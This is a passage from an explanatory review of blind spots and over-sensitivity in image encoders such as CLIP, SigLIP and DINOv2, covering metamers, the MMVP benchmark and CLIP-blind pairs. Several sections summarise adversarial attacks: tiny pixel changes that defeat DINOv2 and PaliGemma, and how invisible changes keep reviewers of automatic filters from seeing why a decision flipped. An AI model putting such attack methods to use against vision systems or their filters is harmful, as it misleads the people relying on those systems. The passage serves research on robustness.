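The search can follow a curved path, but confidence also stayed high along the straight line between its two ends. On these straight lines, ResNet50's confidence in the original class averaged 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the starting photographs. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this structure star-like, meaning that the set has a centre from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. Here the goose is the centre, and the lines run towards a terrier, a meerkat and a meat cleaver.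 Confidence was lower between the lines, averaging 0.56 in triangles with the starting photograph at one corner and two of the final images at the others. For an adversarially trained ResNet50 it averaged 0.83, so training a network to resist tiny changes may make it ignore more of the large ones.

The goose that became a dog should not be over-interpreted, because ResNet50 does not normally mistake a terrier for a goose. The final image looks just like the terrier photograph, but the network labels the two differently, which is over-sensitivity. Compared with the goose, the same image reveals a blind spot. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that one image can show both failures, depending on what it is compared with. The arms also end abruptly, and the network's confidence collapses if the image moves even slightly further along the line.

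The straight-line connection is still a real finding, because ordinary adversarial images do not have it. When the researchers blended an ordinary adversarial image, altered so that ResNet50 put it in a chosen class, with a real photograph of that class, ResNet50's confidence in the class fell almost to zero partway between the two images.

### Tests on general-purpose encoders

Neither of these studies shows that CLIP gives a goose and a dog the same embedding. A classifier only has to choose between fixed labels, whereas CLIP is trained on captions that mention colours, actions, places and much else, which favours keeping more information about the image. Vision-language models also usually take patch tokens as input, not class scores. Jacobsen and colleagues' explanation may still apply to CLIP, because details such as which way a dog is facing rarely help to match an image with its caption.

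Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) tested embeddings directly in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, using ImageBind, a model built on a version of CLIP. ImageBind turns the 150,528 numbers in an image into an embedding of 1,024, so around any image there must be at least 149,504 independent directions in which a small change has almost no effect on the embedding. The researchers tried 10,000 random combinations of these directions, and the embedding barely changed. However, random combinations of pixel changes look like static, so this result does not show that the encoder ignores anything people care about.

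They also used gradient descent to alter one photograph until its whole embedding was close to that of another. This produced pairs of plainly different pictures with almost identical embeddings, which comes close to meeting the strictest condition. But each altered picture looked the same as its original, which had a very different embedding. As with the terrier, the collision occurred because the encoder was over-sensitive to a change that people can't see.

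A later search matched targets with images that were almost blank. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, started with a white image and a caption such as "a photo of a goose". They changed one random colour value at a time and kept the change only if it raised the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the caption's. After 50,000 attempts they had changed about 0.3% of the values, and the images still looked nearly blank to a person. Their average similarity to the captions was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same things. The method also worked on DINOv3, an encoder trained without captions, when the target was the average embedding of a class of photographs.

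A similarity score is a single number, so matching it is more like matching the confidence in one class than matching an embedding. Two embeddings that each have a similarity of 0.33 to a caption can have a similarity to each other anywhere from −0.78 to 1, so a nearly blank image and a photograph of a goose can both score well and have very different embeddings. The search was indeed much harder when the target was the embedding of a particular photograph. Blending a nearly blank image with a real one often made the similarity drop before it recovered, so these images do not seem to lie on the kind of straight arm that Balasubramanian and colleagues found. The nearly blank images also became unreliable after compression, cropping or blurring, and rarely worked on a second encoder.

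*Same Space or Not* (2026) tested 17 encoders from the CLIP, DINOv2 and vision transformer families on images that nobody had optimised to fool them. Each set contained four views, one of which contradicted the others, for example because objects had swapped places. The view whose embedding was least similar to the rest counted as the encoder's answer. People found the odd view 97% of the time, while the encoders did so between 17% and 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The embeddings may still register the contradiction, because a difference in camera angle could easily affect a single similarity score more than the contradiction does.

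## Differences that models register and people cannot see

Human vision also gives some different images the same representation. The cones reduce each light to three totals, and later stages lose spatial detail, especially away from the point of gaze. Vision scientists describe this second loss with pooling models, in which the visual system measures a feature of the image, such as brightness, and keeps only its average over each of many regions. The regions are tiny near the point of gaze and grow in proportion to their distance from it.

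### Metamers for a fixed gaze

Two images with the same averages in every region are metamers for the pooling model. If people discard the same information as the model, the two images should also look identical to a person who keeps looking at the centre. Researchers call them foveated metamers, after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision.

Researchers make foveated metamers much as they make model metamers, by adjusting random noise until its averages within each region match those of a photograph. The scaling, a region's width divided by its distance from the point of gaze, sets the size of the regions. With a scaling of 0.1, a region 10 degrees from the point of gaze is 1 degree wide, and one at 20 degrees is 2 degrees wide, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. At a very small scaling, the metamer is almost a copy of the photograph. As the scaling grows, the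 match constrains the image less, and eventually people notice the difference. The critical scaling is the largest at which they still cannot see the difference.

Broderick and colleagues tested two pooling models with eight observers and 20 grey-scale photographs. One model averaged only brightness. The other also averaged spectral energy, which is roughly the strength of light-dark patterns at four orientations and six sizes. Observers looked at the centre of a large image for a fifth of a second. After a half-second blank, they saw a second image in which either the left or the right half had changed, and had to say which.

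When one of the two images was the original photograph, the critical scaling was about 0.016 for brightness and 0.06 for energy, which corresponds to regions about 0.16 and 0.6 degrees wide at 10 degrees from the point of gaze. In earlier experiments with more complex texture features, the critical scaling was about 12 times the value for brightness. Vision therefore seems to average complex features over larger areas than simple ones.

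The result also depended on what the observers compared. When both images were synthetic, the critical scaling for energy rose to about 0.25, and even with much larger regions the observers were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For brightness, the one observer who tried could not tell two synthetic images apart at any scaling. The reason is clearest in the extreme case where a single region covers the whole image, so that a brightness metamer is static with the same average brightness as the photograph. Two samples of static look the same although nearly every pixel differs, but anyone can tell either of them from the photograph. A model can produce pairs that look identical to people without capturing what people see in the original.

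Starting the search for energy metamers from other photographs instead of noise made pairs of synthetic images easier for one observer to tell apart, because remnants of the starting photographs were visible. It hardly changed how well the observer could tell synthetic images from the original.

These findings hold only while the viewer's gaze is fixed. Anyone who looks directly at the edge of a foveated metamer can see the distortions there, so a person who is free to look around an image misses far less than these experiments might suggest.

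### Scenes that people judge to be the same

In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) let people move their eyes and tested what they had understood of a scene. Their image generator, MetamerGen, works from two sets of DINOv2 patch tokens. One set comes only from the parts of the sharp image where the viewer looked. The other comes from a blurred copy of the whole image and stands in for peripheral vision. The generator fills in the rest with plausible detail.

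Each of 45 participants did 300 trials. In each trial, they looked freely at a photograph until their eyes had rested on one, two, three, five or ten places. The photograph then disappeared for five seconds while MetamerGen produced a new version. Participants saw either the original or the new version for 200 milliseconds and judged whether it was the same as the first image.

Participants judged 29.4% of the generated scenes to be the same. For 12 other participants, MetamerGen used randomly chosen places instead of those the viewer had looked at, and the rate was 27.7%, not significantly different. The blurred copy seems to matter more than the sharp details. In a follow-up with ten people, the rate was 45.8% for scenes generated from the blurred copy alone and 8.4% for those generated from the sharp details alone.

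In the same follow-up, the rate for the full method was 54.5%, nearly twice as high as in the main experiment, even with the same generator. Raina and colleagues suggest that the scenes made from sharp details alone were so obviously different that participants became more willing to call the others the same. The share of scenes that count as metamers therefore depends partly on what else people see in the experiment.

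Pixel-by-pixel similarity between the two images did not predict the judgements. The best predictor was DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements, though all the measures together explained only about 4% of the variation. Participants had to remember the first image during the five-second gap, so some of their errors may be failures of memory rather than sight. The researchers left out photographs containing people or text, which the generator draws badly.

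### Traces of the camera and the file

Encoders register some differences that people miss. Every digital photograph carries faint traces of the camera that took it and of the software that compressed, sharpened or resized it. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 47 frozen encoders preserve these traces in their outputs. Some were trained on images with category labels, some on images alone, and some, like CLIP, on images with captions.

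To test for processing traces, the researchers processed each image with a randomly chosen setting and trained a linear classifier to identify that setting from the embedding. With the best caption-trained encoders, the classifier was more than 80% accurate on the level of JPEG compression (six options), sharpening (three) and resizing (three). Random guessing would be 17% accurate on compression and 33% on the other two. Embeddings from encoders trained on images alone, such as DINOv2, generally contained the least information about these settings.

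Camera traces are harder to isolate, because people photograph different things with different equipment. A classifier might recognise a bird and infer a long lens. The researchers therefore blanked out the central 90% of each photograph, which reduced the encoders' accuracy at recognising the subject almost to chance. With most of the caption-trained encoders, a classifier could still use the remaining border to tell whether the camera was a smartphone with more than 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. SigLIP did worse than the others on camera traces.

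These traces also affect which images an encoder treats as similar. Ramos and colleagues labelled each test image by a vote among the most similar training images. Accuracy rose when training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. It fell when they reversed this, most of all for caption-trained encoders. For one test image, the share of images of the correct class among the ten most similar went from 40% to 80% in the first case and to 20% in the second.

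Such a perfect link between class and compression is artificial. When the researchers assigned the compression settings at random, accuracy was only slightly lower than with uniform settings. In a second test, closer to ordinary use, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, then used one photograph to search for its partner. Some encoders that otherwise almost always found the partner did so less than 85% of the time when the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query.

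Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced this sensitivity to the training data. In a large public collection of captioned images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so an encoder that registers focal length has a clue to the caption. To test this explanation, the researchers recompressed the ImageNet photographs so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting, varied the strength of this link, and trained a ResNet50 on each version. The stronger the link, the more accurately a classifier could read the JPEG setting from the network's features, and the more the setting disturbed recognition. With no link, the features revealed almost nothing about the setting. With a strong link, they also revealed more about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated.

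Randomly blurring training images, changing their colours and turning some of them grey greatly reduced the sensitivity. DINOv2's training included these alterations, which may explain why it carries fewer traces than CLIP. Sensitivity to traces that people cannot see can also help a monitor. Stojnić and colleagues found that it partly explains why some encoders are good at detecting AI-generated images.

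Encoders are less sensitive than people in some respects. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 encoders on the faint striped patterns that vision scientists use to measure the limits of sight. The encoders tended to be less sensitive than people to low contrast, and some gave the same output for a barely visible pattern as for a plain grey field. This is compatible with the result from Ramos and colleagues because the two studies used different measures. Cai and colleagues measured the overall angle between two outputs, whereas Ramos and colleagues trained a classifier to detect one particular difference, and such a classifier can succeed even when the overall angle is small.

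### Small changes with large effects

Camera traces get into images by accident. People can also deliberately alter an image so that it looks the same to people but changes a model's answer. These altered images are called adversarial examples, and they show the most extreme known form of over-sensitivity.

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) measured how small changes to photographs affect a frozen DINOv2 encoder with a simple classifier on top. It identified the objects in 94.89% of unaltered photographs, but in none after each colour value was changed by at most 3 levels out of 255. The same encoder's score at finding photographs of the same landmark fell from 84% to below 1%. The paper also tested PaliGemma, a vision-language model with a frozen SigLIP encoder, using changes aimed only at the encoder. Accuracy fell from 77% to 33% on questions whose answers were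 not numbers or yes or no. These attacks require full access to the encoder's weights, which are public for both DINOv2 and SigLIP.

Larger models resist some kinds of alteration better. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models on photographs altered in several ways, including overlaid geometric patterns, changed colours and unusual artistic styles. They counted how often an alteration made a model mislabel an image it had labelled correctly before. This rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. A tenfold increase in training data went with a fall of about 3 points, but most of that was because larger models tend to have more training data. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, at 10.3%.

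Most of these changes are plainly visible, and none of them exploited the model's weights, so the trend does not show that larger encoders resist the tiny changes that defeated DINOv2. People still did better than the models in a test with six participants and one kind of geometric pattern. The participants' accuracy stayed above 93% at every strength, while the best models got about 13% of the images wrong at the highest strength.

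Zimmerli and colleagues also mention that in earlier research on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, resistance to adversarial changes levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too. If a change has made a cat look like a dog, a model that still labels the image "cat" is wrong, even though it counts as robust.

### Trading one mismatch for the other

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) focuses on this complication. Let *f*(*x*) be the label a model gives image *x*, and *O*(*x*) the label people give it. Suppose the model labels *x* correctly, and *x*′ is an altered version no further than ε from *x* by some measure of distance. The researchers define two ways the model can go wrong on *x*′.

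- In a sensitivity example, the model's label changes, so *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*). The definition assumes that a change smaller than ε never alters what people see.
- In an invariance example, people see something else, so *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*), but the model's label stays the same.

Developers usually make a model robust by training it to keep its label for every change to an image up to a chosen distance. But common distance measures don't always place images of the same class closer to the original than images of another class. Two samples of static can differ in nearly every pixel and look the same, while changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. In a photographic example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by exactly the same distance as adding random noise that was invisible.

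Suppose an image shows a 3. The nearest image that people read as a 5 is at distance 10 from it, and another image that people still read as a 3 is at distance 15. If the developer makes the model give the same label to every image within distance 8, the model could still mislabel the second 3. Extending the distance to 15 would prevent that but force the model to call the 5 a 3, and no other distance avoids both risks.

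A better measure of distance would remove the trade-off, but finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. If a measure always placed images of the same class closest together, a developer could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. The trade-off therefore applies to robustness defined by an imperfect distance and does not rule out a model that makes neither kind of error.

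The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One model was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of the test images correctly however their pixels were changed, as long as no pixel changed by more than 40% of the range from black to white. The researchers made 100 altered digits within this limit automatically and 50 by hand, and asked 40 people to read a selection of them.

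The model gave 96% of the automatically altered digits their original label, as the guarantee would suggest. But people read many of them as different digits, and the model's labels matched people's on only about 60% (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the hand-made examples, the labels matched 12% of the time, about what random guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof behind the guarantee is correct, but it was a mistake to assume that changes of this size leave the digit the same.

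An ordinary model agreed with people on 51% of the automatically altered digits that people read differently from the originals, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust models. Models trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less than those trained to resist smaller ones.

A robust model can make this mistake and still score well on ordinary digits, because those images contain clues that reliably predict the digit but don't define it. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes to the image hardly affect that number. Rotating and shifting the training images as well made the robust models agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than the unprotected model.

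This and the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier for people to recognise can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Metamer experiments compare internal activity across unrestricted changes to an image, whereas Tramèr and colleagues studied final labels within a fixed distance. Training could make a network's internal activity more like human vision overall and still make its labels too insensitive to changes near each training image.

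### Does the trade-off hold for large encoders?

Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, a set of small images of single digits, because it was the only image task on which developers had made models robust to large changes. They expected the same conflict wherever images contain small objects, since covering a small object may change an image as little as harmless noise does. The CIFAR-10 images that fool people also suggest this conflict, but neither result measures the trade-off in an encoder like CLIP.

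Standard versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 have had no adversarial training, so they have not traded sensitivity for robustness. Tiny changes defeat them, and they also have blind spots. The trade-off would matter most for a developer who uses adversarial training to protect them against tiny changes. Such training may not remove the blind spots. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found that an adversarially trained ResNet50 still had invariances that neither people nor other networks fully shared.

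To settle the question, researchers would have to make large changes to natural images that leave a modern encoder's output the same, and measure how large the changes must be before people see something different. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that studies of how human recognition changes with the size of an alteration had not yet covered large changes that leave a model's label the same.

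### What a person checking the input can see

Over-sensitivity causes a different problem for human oversight than a blind spot does. If an encoder misses which way a dog is facing, a person can see the mistake by looking at the photograph. When an invisible change has altered the model's answer, the person may still notice that the answer is wrong, but they cannot see why from the photograph. If they also cannot judge the answer independently, as with a difficult medical scan, they cannot detect the error by looking at the image.

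Suppose an automatic filter blocks one copy of a photograph and approves another that differs only in its compression. A reviewer who opens both sees the same picture and may look for an explanation in its content, where there is none. Software can show that the files differ, but recompression changes many pixels slightly, so a list of the differences does not show which ones affected the decision.

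An image's appearance also does not seem to show how vulnerable it is to adversarial changes. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) compared measurable properties of 200 images, such as texture and the number of objects, with how susceptible the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was to adversarial changes to each image. The measure that best predicted susceptibility in older image networks had almost no correlation with it in this model (−0.05). A reviewer who could check only some of the images could not use that measure to find the ones most at risk.

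## Ordinary photographs that an encoder confuses

Most synthesised metamers look like noise, so researchers also search existing photographs for pairs that look different to people but have nearly the same embedding. A collection of a million photographs contains about 500 billion pairs, too many to check by eye, so researchers use a second encoder, called the reference encoder, in place of a person for the first round of the search.

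### Finding CLIP-blind pairs

*Eyes Wide Shut?* applied this method to ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, two large image collections. The encoder under test was a version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, and the reference was DINOv2. The search kept a pair of images *x* and *y* if

cos(CLIP(*x*), CLIP(*y*)) > 0.95 and cos(DINOv2(*x*), DINOv2(*y*)) < 0.6.

In other words, the angle between the two CLIP embeddings had to be less than about 18 degrees, and the angle between the two DINOv2 embeddings more than about 53 degrees. The researchers call pairs that meet both conditions CLIP-blind pairs. If two images clearly differ but CLIP gives them nearly the same embedding, that embedding probably leaves out something about at least one of them.

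The search only produces candidates, since DINOv2 may also separate two images over a difference that nobody cares about. The researchers therefore looked at the pairs, identified a visible detail that CLIP had missed, and wrote questions about it.

### The MMVP benchmark

The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. Both images in a pair have the same question and two answer options, but different right answers (*ESC*, 2026). For example, one question is whether a butterfly's wings are closer to being open or closed. The model receives one image at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. Random guessing gets 50% of the questions right but only 25% of the pairs.

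A model can systematically score below 25%, the score expected from random guessing. If the two images in a pair give the model the same input, it will tend to give the same answer for both, and exactly one of those answers will be right. A model that did this on every pair would get 50% of the questions right but none of the pairs. So would a model that ignored the images and answered from the wording of the question.

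Four volunteers answered an average of 95.7% of the questions correctly, which would be about 92% of the pairs if their mistakes were independent. The two best models, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4V, got only 40.7% and 38.7% of the pairs right. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses CLIP, got 24.7%. The researchers checked whether the question format was lowering GPT-4V's score, but the score hardly changed when they swapped the two options (40.3%) or labelled them with numbers instead of letters (37.3%).

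They then gave GPT-4 the questions and asked it which visual patterns the encoder handled poorly. It listed nine: the direction something faces, the presence of a particular feature, the state of an object, the number of objects, their relative positions, colour, physical structure, text, and the camera's viewpoint.

### Larger encoders trained on captions

A second version of the benchmark tests encoders without a language model. It has 135 pairs, 15 for each pattern, and every image has a short caption. The encoder has to pick the right image for both captions in a pair. If the images have embeddings *u*₁ and *u*₂ and their captions have embeddings *t*₁ and *t*₂, all scaled to the same length, it succeeds when

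*t*₁·(*u*₁ − *u*₂) > 0 and *t*₂·(*u*₁ − *u*₂) < 0.

The test therefore depends on the text encoder as well as the image encoder. If the two captions have nearly the same embedding, both products will usually have the same sign, so the system will pick the same image for both captions.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* tested ten encoders trained to match images with captions. Their average scores ranged from 19.3%, for OpenAI's original CLIP ViT-L/14, to 39.3%. The largest encoder, with 5 billion parameters, scored 33.3%, lower than several with under 1 billion. Higher image resolution raised the original CLIP's score only from 19.3% to 20.0%, and lowered the scores of two other encoders. The researchers concluded that scale helped with colour and the state of objects but did not solve the other seven patterns.

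Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair is worth 6.67 percentage points and the scores for single patterns are noisy. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) therefore warns against interpreting them individually. On viewpoint, for example, the original CLIP got two pairs right and a version of SigLIP got eight, which could reasonably count as progress. The evidence for orientation is firmer, since none of the ten encoders got more than four right.

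The researchers also compared the encoders' weak patterns with those of full vision-language models. Across the nine patterns, CLIP's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 with those of InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP. This is to be expected if the models inherit their weaknesses from the encoder. With only nine data points, however, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.71 correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The correlations for Google's closed models Bard and Gemini were similar, at 0.79 and 0.72. The researchers took this as a sign that those models were also limited by CLIP's weaknesses, but some patterns may be harder for any system. For GPT-4V the correlation was only 0.31.

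### How newer models score

Newer models do much better on MMVP. In *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026), GPT-5 got 77.3% of the pairs right, twice GPT-4V's score. It answered 87.7% of the individual questions correctly, still below the four volunteers' score.

Many recent papers report only the share of questions answered correctly, which gives higher figures than the method behind the 2024 scores. *Visual-OPSD* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5 at 86.3%, GPT-4o at 84.7% and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B at 80.0%. It describes the benchmark as having 150 items, but some of its scores, such as 76.33%, are impossible with that number and must be shares of the 300 questions. Comparing these figures with GPT-4V's 38.7% would greatly overstate the progress.

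*AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 models both ways. GPT-4o got 71.0% of the pairs right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 69.3%. The best was Meta's Llama 3.2 90B at 84.2%, and the worst was Grok 4 at 39.7%. These averages give each pattern equal weight, although the number of pairs per pattern ranges from 7 to 35.

The table compares the ten encoders from 2024 with these 11 models. Each figure is an average share of pairs. The encoders matched captions, while the models answered questions, so the order of the patterns is more informative than the difference between the columns.

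| Pattern | Ten encoders matching captions | Eleven later models answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13% | 57% |
| Text | 15% | 67% |
| Relative position | 19% | 52% |
| Presence of a feature | 19% | 80% |
| Number of objects | 23% | 56% |
| Physical structure | 30% | 69% |
| Viewpoint | 35% | 58% |
| State of an object | 53% | 63% |
| Colour | 57% | 75% |

The encoders and the later models are both weak at orientation, position and counting. But the later models are good at detecting whether a feature is present, which the encoders were not, and the overall correlation between the columns is only about 0.3. Part of the mismatch may arise because Basappa and colleagues sorted the questions into patterns themselves. Even so, the weaknesses of 2024 encoders are a poor predictor of those of later models.

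It is not clear why scores have risen so much. Encoders may have improved. *AppCon-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the appearance of materials, suggests that Qwen3-VL may do better than LLaVA-1.6 partly because its encoder is based on SigLIP 2 instead of CLIP. Newer models may also have been trained on the test's photographs or questions. The MMVP photographs come from widely used collections, and the questions have been public since early 2024. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that models may have trained on the images in such collections.

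A newer benchmark shows that models still struggle with easy visual tasks. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in October 2025 for problems that people find easy but leading chatbots got wrong. On the image questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.7%. No model scored above 60% on counting objects in images. There were only about 43 image questions, and students had chosen them because models failed. Some may also require reasoning as well as sight, so the scores do not measure encoder blind spots specifically. The newest models of late 2026 may do better.

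### The same search on text

The search for CLIP-blind pairs grew out of earlier research on CLIP's text encoder. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, a system that searches for pairs of sentences with different meanings but nearly the same CLIP embedding. Many image generators generate images from this embedding, so they may produce the same picture for both sentences.

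MultiMon works in three steps.

1. It compares all pairs of sentences in a collection of captions. It keeps the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity among those whose similarity in a reference encoder, DistilRoBERTa, is below 0.7.
2. It gives these pairs to a language model, which describes the general kinds of difference that CLIP seems to miss.
3. It asks a language model to write new pairs from each description.

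GPT-4 found 14 kinds of failure. For instance, CLIP tended to miss negation and the difference between "a few" and "many". Without the 150 pairs, GPT-4 came up with only two of the 14, so it was not just repeating information about CLIP from its training.

To see whether these failures affected finished systems, the researchers took 100 of the new pairs and gave each to one of four image generators. Two of the researchers then judged whether each image matched its sentence, without knowing which method had produced the pair. At least one image was wrong for 80% of the pairs. The same was true of about 20% of 100 baseline pairs, which GPT-4 had written after seeing random pairs of captions. The failure rate rose with the CLIP similarity of the two sentences.

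This is good evidence that the search finds sentences that cause errors, but weaker evidence that CLIP causes those errors, because the two sets of pairs also differed in content. An image generator with a perfect text encoder might still fail to draw exactly four chairs.

Tong and colleagues partly tested this by trying 27 of their examples on two image generators that do not rely on CLIP's text encoder. DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model trained only on text, and DALL-E 3 uses an encoder that OpenAI has not disclosed. About 70% of the examples also failed on each generator. The researchers suggest that different encoders may share blind spots because of gaps in their training data. But they had chosen these examples to illustrate their paper, and without a baseline it is unclear how many ordinary sentences would also have failed. Some failures did depend on the encoder. When the researchers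 ran the whole search on T5, it confused sentences containing ambiguous pronouns, which CLIP did not.

### What the reference encoder misses

The search can only find differences that the reference encoder detects. If both CLIP and DINOv2 give two photographs similar embeddings, no person sees the pair, however different the photographs look.

Such shared omissions are likely. DINOv2's training blurs images and changes their colours, which encourages similar embeddings for images that differ mainly in sharpness or colour, so the search may miss many pairs that differ only in colour. In *Same Space or Not*, encoders from both the CLIP and DINOv2 families did worse than guessing at finding the view that contradicted the others in a set.

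*Eyes Wide Shut?* also compares DINOv2 with a person more directly. The researchers trained versions of LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, with different encoders. The model got 5.5% of the MMVP pairs right with CLIP and 13.4% with DINOv2, both well below chance. A mixture of the two encoders did better than either alone. The language model may have had trouble using DINOv2's output, since the DINOv2 version also became worse at following instructions. But DINOv2 clearly separated every pair in the test, so even when the reference encoder registers a difference, a model that uses it may not answer correctly.

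*Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) did without a reference encoder. The researchers took pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99 and looked for obvious differences themselves. This avoids DINOv2's blind spots but takes far more human effort, and their final set had only 101 images.

Their results also show that an error on such an image does not always come from the encoder. GPT-4o answered 60.4% of their yes-or-no questions correctly but described the same details correctly 84.2% of the time, so in at least some cases the information had evidently reached the language model.

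### How the selection affects the scores

The 150 MMVP pairs come from searching an enormous number of possible pairs for ones that CLIP confuses. CLIP would do better on random photographs, so a low score on these pairs does not mean that it often confuses photographs in ordinary use.

The selection also makes CLIP look worse than other encoders. Suppose two equally good encoders each confuse 1% of all pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher tests both on pairs that the first one confuses, the first fails on every pair and the second on only 1%. *un²CLIP* (2025) points out that the MMVP pairs were selected against the original CLIP in this way. The two versions of that model had the lowest scores of the ten encoders, but their scores are weak evidence of how much better the other eight are in general.

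Not every CLIP-blind pair causes errors. Huang and colleagues ran a similar search on COCO, another collection of photographs, with slightly looser thresholds for CLIP. They wrote 800 questions about the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, and GPT-4V answered 74.5% of them correctly. It got every question about shape right, but only 28% of those about orientation. The questions covered eight properties equally, so many of them may not have been about the detail that CLIP missed. Still, the low score on orientation agrees with the MMVP results.

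### Blind spots common to a training method

Feather and colleagues found that metamers made for the late layers of one network were usually as unrecognisable to other networks as they were to people. By contrast, CLIP-blind pairs were selected because the original CLIP confused them, but each of the other encoders also failed on more than 60% of them in the encoder-only test. This suggests that the other encoders' mistakes are related to the original CLIP's, unlike in the example above.

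These encoders differ in size and training data, and SigLIP also has a different training objective, but they all learned by matching images with captions. That task rarely depends on which way a dog is facing, and collecting more captions of the same kind does not change this. This would explain why larger encoders still struggle with orientation but do better on colour, which captions often mention.

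The encoders may have failed because matching captions to two images that differ in one detail is hard, not because they share CLIP's blind spots. Testing this would require pairs that CLIP separates well, and the benchmark includes none. The failures may also extend beyond encoders trained on captions. LLaVA scored below chance with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, and many of MultiMon's examples also failed with T5, a text-only model.

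Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by also searching for pairs of photographs that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates, then testing a range of encoders on both sets of pairs with the same kind of readout. If the training method is responsible, encoders trained on captions should do badly on the original pairs and well on the new ones, and encoders trained on images alone should do the opposite.

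## Whether the information is lost in the encoder or ignored afterwards

When a vision-language model labels a left-facing dog as right-facing, either the encoder's output never contained the direction (a representation failure), or it did but the rest of the model did not use it (a utilisation failure). The wrong answer is the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internals to tell which failure occurred. The right repair depends on the type of failure, because a better language model cannot recover a detail that the encoder dropped, and improving the encoder helps little if the language model does not use the information it already receives.

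Some wrong answers come from missing knowledge rather than a failure to see, as when a model recognises a palace but does not know which country it is in. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) identify these cases by checking whether the model can confirm what the picture shows, and then whether it answers correctly once the question names the object. They warn that the resulting labels describe the model's behaviour in these tests and do not prove what caused an error. The dispute about encoders mostly concerns simpler questions that a person can answer just by looking.

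### The same encoder with a different reader

*Eyes Wide Shut?* traced many errors in vision-language models to CLIP. Li, Koh and Du (2024) raise the main objection in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*. They compared CLIP with three vision-language models that contain the same CLIP image encoder with frozen weights. If that encoder had lost a detail, none of the three models could recover it.

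Most of their tests used What'sUp, a set of photographs in which the objects stay the same and only their arrangement changes. The system has to match two images to their captions, such as "a dog left of a table" and "a dog right of a table". CLIP chooses the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The researchers asked the other models whether each caption described the image and compared the probabilities of a "yes". The table gives the share of pairs in which both matches were right. Random guessing would get 25%.

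| Test | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, first set | 1.9% | 93.2% |
| Left or right, second set | 10.8% | 97.1% |
| On or under | 23.3% | 52.4% |
| In front or behind | 7.8% | 52.9% |
| MMVP | 14.0% | 36.0% |

On the first test CLIP matched 49.0% of the individual images correctly but only 1.9% of the pairs, so it must have given both images the same caption about 94% of the time. (The MMVP scores are not comparable with those in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, because Li and colleagues turned the questions into captions.)

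CLIP's text encoder could also have caused this failure, so the researchers tried several changes to CLIP while keeping the image encoder frozen. Training on LLaVA-1.5's data left the score on the first test at 1.9%. Using the patch tokens, with information about their positions, raised it to 22.3%, still below chance. Adding a stronger text encoder, made from a Llama 3 language model, then lowered it to 10.7%.

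The most informative experiment changed LLaVA-1.5 instead, training one version on all 576 patch tokens and another on only CLIP's pooled embedding. On the first left/right test, the patch-token version scored 68.9% and the pooled-embedding version scored 8.7%. (The 68.9% is lower than the 93.2% above because it comes from the researchers' own, cheaper training run.) Both versions used the same language model, so the difference must come from what the encoder passed on.

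This largely reconciles the two studies. *Eyes Wide Shut?* selected its image pairs by comparing pooled embeddings, which do seem to have a blind spot for left and right. The patch tokens, which most vision-language models use, do not seem to have this blind spot.

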